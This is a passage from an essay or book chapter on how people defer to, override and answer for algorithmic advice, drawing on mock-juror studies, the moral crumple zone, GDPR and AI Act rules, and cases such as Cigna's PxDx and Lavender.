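Herrington gave his opponents an argument they could use for years when he departed from a published ranking. In its January 1987 report to Congress, Washington State stressed that the department had chosen Hanford even though it ranked lowest (reproduced in Washington State Nuclear Waste Board, 1987). But following the ranking would not have prevented every challenge, since Nevada filed five lawsuits on the day of the announcement even though its site ranked first.

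Doctors face a similar problem when a tool's recommendation appears in a patient's record. In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,334 American adults acted as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

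| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overriding a correct AI warning than for making the mistake without AI. Agreeing with an AI that made the same mistake offered little protection, since the differences from having no AI could easily be due to chance. Participants tended to be more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong, perhaps because they could then see why a radiologist might reject its warning.

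Every radiologist in that experiment had missed something, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through further tests.

How the radiologist reaches the decision may matter too. In a later mock-juror experiment by members of the same group, the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About three quarters of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only with the AI's result, but just over half did if the radiologist had also read it before seeing that result. A separate first reading could give doctors some protection when they disagree with a tool.

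In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not soften their judgment in the same way.

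Participants seemed to care both whether the treatment was normal and whether the doctor had followed the advice, so this result doesn't mean that people will excuse anything a tool recommends. A doctor is probably safest when the tool recommends what most doctors would have done anyway.

Evidence about public officials gives less support to the fear of blame. In 2024, Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy published two survey experiments, using three representative American samples, about judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. They found that people did not generally blame judges less for following the algorithm or more for overriding it. The effect of the algorithm's advice also did not differ significantly from that of advice from other sources. Some people blamed the judge more for following the algorithm, because they thought the judge had given up responsibility for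 the decision.

The difference may arise because a scan that the AI flagged correctly shows jurors what the radiologist could have found, whereas a judge who releases someone has made an uncertain prediction. People may also expect judges to use their own discretion. None of these experiments tested juries that had heard a full trial, and legal responsibility depends on rules that survey participants don't apply.

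### Why deferring can be safer

Decision-makers' choices depend on the blame they expect, even if that expectation is wrong. Suppose a radiologist thinks that, for the patient, a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up scan. Under the threshold formula, she should order the scan when the risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

Now suppose a tool flags the image. She still puts the risk at 7%, but she knows that missing a cancer after a warning could lead to a lawsuit. If she counts that possible harm to herself as equal to another ten needless scans, her threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. She orders the scan, though she would not have done so for the patient's sake alone.

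The tool changed the clinician's decision but not her opinion about the patient. The recommendation influenced her because someone could later use it to judge her. A hospital that saw only her high acceptance rate might conclude that she trusted the tool or had stopped looking carefully at the images. Extra training in spotting wrong advice would not solve the problem.

Following the tool's warning is safer for the clinician because much of the burden of a false alarm falls on other people. The patient has a needless scan and the hospital pays for it, while the clinician avoids the risk of having ignored a warning. If the tool gives many false alarms, the needless scans and their expense add up. An organization can reduce the pressure to follow warnings by recording how often they are wrong and protecting staff who give a sensible reason for overriding them.

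Trying to avoid blame can also make people more lenient. If Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results is right, a lenient recommendation gave judges some protection from blame for releasing people. The mock jurors gave radiologists much less protection for agreeing with an AI, so doctors and judges may face different incentives.

### Separating influence from justification

The simplest evidence of whether advice influenced a decision is a judgement recorded before the person saw the advice, as in judge-advisor experiments. If an official writes down site A but chooses site C after seeing a ranking that favours C, the advice probably made a difference. If she keeps A and cites the parts of the analysis that support it, she may have used the advice only to justify her choice.

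The record has to be honest and reasonably firm. An official who knows that auditors will compare the two judgements could write something vague, or delay writing it until she has heard informally what the analysis will recommend.

Dated drafts can provide similar evidence about a past decision. The Energy Department had published draft assessments of the five sites in December 1984, using simpler ranking methods. It adopted the more rigorous method after receiving more than 20,000 comments and criticism from the National Academy board. The Radioactive Exchange noted that the same three sites were the top three in both the 1984 draft and the final decision.

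| Site | Draft ranking, December 1984 | New analysis, May 1986 | Secretary's final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaf Smith | Joint 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hanford | Joint 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Richton Dome | 4 | 2 | Not chosen |
| Davis Canyon | 5 | 4 | Not chosen |

The new analysis moved Richton Dome up and Hanford down, but the department selected the same sites, which is good evidence that the new ranking did not change its choice. It is weaker evidence that officials were unwilling to change their minds, because some of their reasons, such as the preference for different kinds of rock, applied in both years. The analysis may also have influenced the reasons they gave, since it showed how much the ranking depended on cost.

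Drafts from early 1986 would be better evidence of why officials excluded cost. If they had planned to do so before they saw the new ranking, the exclusion would look like consistent policy, but if they first proposed it after Hanford came last, it would look more like a search for a method that produced the answer they wanted. The 1984 guidelines answer only part of this question, because they gave cost a low priority but did not require the department to ignore it.

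Providing advice in a random subset of cases is the best way to test its effect on decisions that an institution makes many times. A trial in Utah showed that most of the releases that matched the tool's advice would probably have happened without it. Such a trial can measure the average effect of the advice, but it can't identify which defendants' cases the advice changed.

A trial of this kind also does not show whether judges follow a recommendation because it persuades them or because they expect to need it as a defence. A court could try to separate these reasons by showing judges the recommendation in every case, randomly choosing whether it will go into the case file, and telling them the choice before they decide. If judges followed the recommendation more often when it was going into the file, that would suggest that concern about justifying their decisions had affected what they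 decided.

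## Who answers for an advised decision

A judge who follows a recommendation partly to protect herself expects that she may later have to answer for the result. Answering can mean explaining the decision, correcting it if it was wrong, or bearing the penalty, and someone can do one of these without the others. When the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, ministers bore a political penalty, but families did not learn why officials had suspected them or get any money back as a result.

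Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that scores claims for likely fraud. A caseworker rejects a claim because of its high score, but the score came from another person's records. When the claimant complains, the tool's maker, the office and the caseworker can each treat every duty as belonging to one of the others.

| Duty | Maker of the tool | Institution | Person who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
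| Explain | Knows the formula, but may call it a trade secret | Knows its own rules, but may not have the formula | Knows the case, but may see only the score |
| Correct | Can repair the tool, but can't reopen the case | Can reopen the case, but may wait for an appeal | May need permission to change anything |
| Bear the penalty | Says it only supplied advice | Says an employee decided | Says she followed procedure |

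Everything in the table could be true at once. Correcting an error also requires both reopening the case and repairing the tool. The Allegheny call workers who rejected mistaken flags may have spared those families an investigation, but the database fault kept producing wrong scores for others.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

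One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information that resulted from other people's choices.

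Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how rules can settle the blame in advance. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring such systems. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A supplier that labels its risk score "for decision support only" similarly makes the user responsible for any bad decision.

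The third case was still open when Elish wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software controlled the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of its drivers.

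That outcome fits Elish's pattern, but the idea needs to be applied with care, because Vasquez was not doing the one task she had and was partly to blame. The complaint is that she alone received a criminal penalty.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. An early, thorough investigation may therefore protect operators from blame.

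Her cases involve machines that acted by themselves, and she studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. People who receive advice have more formal control than a safety driver, so they are easier to blame. Whether that is fair depends on whether they could realistically have decided otherwise. The caseworker shares responsibility for the error if her screen showed the wrong date of birth and she had ten minutes for the file. But if she had thirty seconds and saw only the score, her review was nominal, and the office that arranged the work should answer for the error.

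### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

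The word "solely" seems to exclude advisory systems, since a person makes the final decision. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), took a different view in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

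In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU reasoned that if only the lender counted as the decision-maker, the applicant couldn't demand the extra information from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have it to provide. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. In that case, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court that referred the case doubted that national law provided an exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

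The ruling rests on the German court's account that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that this is a finding of fact, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another. The CJEU set no percentage of cases above which advice becomes a decision.

"Almost all cases" also measures how often banks' decisions agreed with the score, which is a poor guide to how much the score influenced them. Without the score, banks might have refused many of the same applicants because of their income and debts. This weakness seems tolerable in a rule meant to protect people, because an applicant cannot find out what the bank would have done without the score. It would matter more if a court used the same test to decide how much blame the bank's staff deserved.

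### What an explanation has to contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet did not give her a meaningful explanation of the logic behind the assessment. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

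Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn, for example, that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. She could then check her record for payments wrongly marked as missed.

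A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

After the two rulings, a lender and a scoring company can no longer each send the applicant to the other for an explanation, at least when the score is decisive. But these extra rights depend on Article 22. If a loan officer weighs the score against everything else in the file, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant may lose those rights even though the score still counted against her. A lender can also try to avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who never disagrees with the score.

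The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that human intervention could become a formality in areas such as hiring and credit. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes a draft compromise among member states that left the change out, though that draft was only a negotiating text.

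### Meaningful involvement in Britain, warnings in Wisconsin

Britain has already loosened its general ban on solely automated significant decisions. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can make most such decisions if they tell people, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify.

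The British test concerns the person's involvement in the decision, while the EU test from the SCHUFA ruling concerns the score's role in it. Suppose a loan officer reads every file for half an hour and then refuses everyone with a low score. Her involvement might well be meaningful under the British test, but the score could still play a determining role under the EU test. The British test is better for identifying nominal review, while the EU test is better for applying the law to the company that made the score.

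The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the assessment when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the tool's maker, Northpointe, kept its method secret.

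The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he couldn't see the weights. Judges may consider COMPAS, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons that support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

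These conditions make the judge answer for the sentence, but they are hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but he had already seen them, and a judge influenced by them could give the same independent reasons. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked and had declined Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

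The EU and Wisconsin courts treated the same claim of trade secrecy differently. In the EU, a judge or regulator can inspect the disputed information and decide how much the person may see. In Wisconsin, the sentencing judge received a warning that the information was missing, but could not tell from it what to be careful about.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates advisory systems directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and some work by police and courts. Article 14 requires makers to design tools for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a tool's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The Act also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a tool gives recommendations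 for human decisions.

Awareness gives little protection, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong diagnoses. Article 26 sets more practical duties. An organization that uses a high-risk tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool and generally keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An employer that gives a reviewer no power to disagree would therefore be in breach itself, which should make it harder to blame the reviewer alone.

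Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organization that made it to explain the tool's role in making the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so it can help a loan applicant whose loan officer actually weighed the score. The right covers most of the listed high-risk uses, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

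A tool on the high-risk list can avoid that status if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Tools that profile people cannot use this exemption, so most individual risk scores probably remain subject to the high-risk rules. For other tools, the maker is the first to assess whether the exemption applies, and it may know little about how much its customers rely on them.

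These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 of the Act was not postponed, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were, so the right to an explanation probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

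A high-risk tool already in use on the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender that introduces a scoring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the requirements indefinitely. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from its maker for injury or damaged property. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of losing a benefit or a loan.

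### Rejecting insurance claims in batches

Nominal review is easiest to recognise when somebody has measured how long it takes. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. Former employees said that company doctors then signed off on rejecting the claims that didn't match, in batches and without opening patients' files.

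According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, medical reviewers rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of review, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim.

Cigna denied that its doctors rejected requests without examining them. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped it pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the check came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. That answers part of the complaint, but a patient could still have to pay the bill.

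In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it had used the system to avoid the individual review it owed them. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. A central issue was the insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide medical necessity. The judge ruled on whether the allegations could support a case, not on whether they were true.

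Speed alone doesn't show the rejections were wrong. If a plan never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis, comparing two codes may be enough, and a doctor adds nothing by reading the file. But then the company could call the decision automatic and answer for the list. A doctor's signature implies that someone considered whether this patient was an exception, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

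### Approving targets in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call alleged that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to help select targets in Gaza. Their reporting, which they shared with *The Guardian*, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

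According to these sources, the army authorised wide use of the list after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, often checking only that the person was a man. One told *The Guardian* that he added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The two accounts conflict on the central question of whether analysts did this, and the public has no access to the records that could settle it.

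If the officers' account is right, the problem goes beyond the 20 seconds. Checking that a target is male can catch a case in which the system has marked a woman by mistake. It can't catch a man whom the system has confused with someone else or wrongly linked to an armed group. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been there in error, and this check would have missed nearly all of the men among them. (The reports don't establish how many people on the list the army attacked.)

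The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. That duty applies to the commanders who decided that 20 seconds was enough for verification, as well as to the officer who had to do it in that time. The commanders were also responsible for choosing the rating at which a person became a target. The AI Act would not apply even to a European army using such a system this way, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

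### Does human oversight legitimise faulty tools?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in a 2022 article that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made without a person, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. His first objection was that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart.

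The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, an agency can adopt a tool it could not have defended as an automatic system. On this view, the oversight rule helps create the moral crumple zone, because the reviewer's presence reassures the public, and the agency and supplier can blame her when something goes wrong.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes a related argument about what he calls the "oversight fallacy". Reviewers see a tool's output only after others have chosen its objective, its data and the trade-offs it makes, so a tool can produce unfair results while working as intended. The health tool that ranked patients by cost is a good example, since a doctor checking one patient's score would have had no reason to suspect that cost was the wrong target. Santoro cites Allegheny's child-welfare tool as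 a case of authority passing to software, but it supports his argument less well because workers there often rejected its mistaken flags.

The Allegheny case is also evidence against Green's argument, as are the tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic study who improved on their algorithm. Green's evidence supports the claim that oversight often fails. That is enough reason to reject oversight as a default safeguard, but not to conclude that it can't work.

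In a 2023 article on humans in the loop, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price gave a different reply, pointing out that institutions include people for many reasons besides correcting errors. A person can hear an objection, explain the outcome, or show respect to someone whose liberty or income is at stake. A reviewer who never improves accuracy may still be worth having for these reasons, but the institution then has to state them, and it can't also count her as protection against a faulty tool.

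Green wanted agencies to show that a tool is appropriate for the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public and its representatives would review this case before the agency could adopt the tool. But an agency's existing decisions may be worse than the tool's and have never had to pass such a test, so a strict requirement for new tools could protect a bad status quo. Public approval also doesn't guarantee that a tool is good, since a legislature may like a harsh tool because it is harsh. Still, Green's first requirement seems right. If an agency's case for a tool depends on human review, the agency should have evidence that the review works.

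### Comparing the remedies

Many offices ask for reasons only when someone departs from the advice, which makes agreement the easier choice. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation but not to open one. Asking for a short reason whether workers follow or reject the advice would remove that imbalance and give the affected person something to contest. The reason should mention a fact from the file besides the score. Even then, busy staff may paste in a standard sentence or have a language model write a plausible one, so written reasons are more useful as explanations than as proof that anyone thought about the case.

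Logs are harder to fake, and they can show which version of the tool produced the advice, what the reviewer opened, how long she spent and what she decided. The figure of 1.2 seconds at Cigna came from such records. An office that discovers a fault also needs logs to find everyone the fault affected. The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months may be too short if a fault stays hidden for a year. Logs can't show whether the reviewer paid attention, though, and staff who know they are being timed may leave files open for longer.

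Override rates are easy to monitor but can't show on their own whether review works. They are more useful for deciding what to investigate, for instance when one team overrides ten times as often as another with similar cases. Turning the rate into a target is dangerous. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But if staff had such a target, the monitoring discouraged them from using their own judgement.

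Naming an owner is the most direct way to deal with duties that nobody has accepted. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* calls for officials with the power to override or suspend a system, and for clear lines of responsibility before it goes into use. In the benefits office, the owner would make sure that the claimant got an explanation, reopen similar cases and make the supplier repair the fault. She would need a budget, access to the logs and a contract that obliges the supplier to cooperate. Without these, the institution would only have shifted the blame to someone more senior who also has little control over the system.

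Requiring proof before deployment that reviewers catch errors is the most demanding remedy and the only one that tests whether they do. An institution could give reviewers realistic past cases with known answers, plant wrong recommendations among the right ones, and measure how often they reject each kind. It has to measure both because reviewers can reject correct recommendations too. If a tool makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations a year, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 60% of the wrong ones, they catch 300 errors but may also reject some of the 9,500 correct recommendations.

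| Right recommendations that reviewers also reject | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 3% | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| 10% | 300 | 950 | 1,150 |

Without review, the office would make 500 errors. Reviewers who catch most of the tool's mistakes can still more than double that total by rejecting correct recommendations, which far outnumber the mistakes. If they reject more than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations, the office would make fewer errors by following the tool every time.

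A test with 200 planted errors would measure the 60% to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to tell useful review from nominal review. The test conditions have to match the real job, including the usual workload, because reviewers' performance with ten minutes per case reveals little about how they will perform with thirty seconds. Errors also need to be about as rare as in practice, which makes the test longer and more expensive. The test works only where somebody knows the right answer. A bail court's records don't show the right answer for anyone the court detained, so the court would have to rely on a randomised trial or on cases with errors in the recorded facts.
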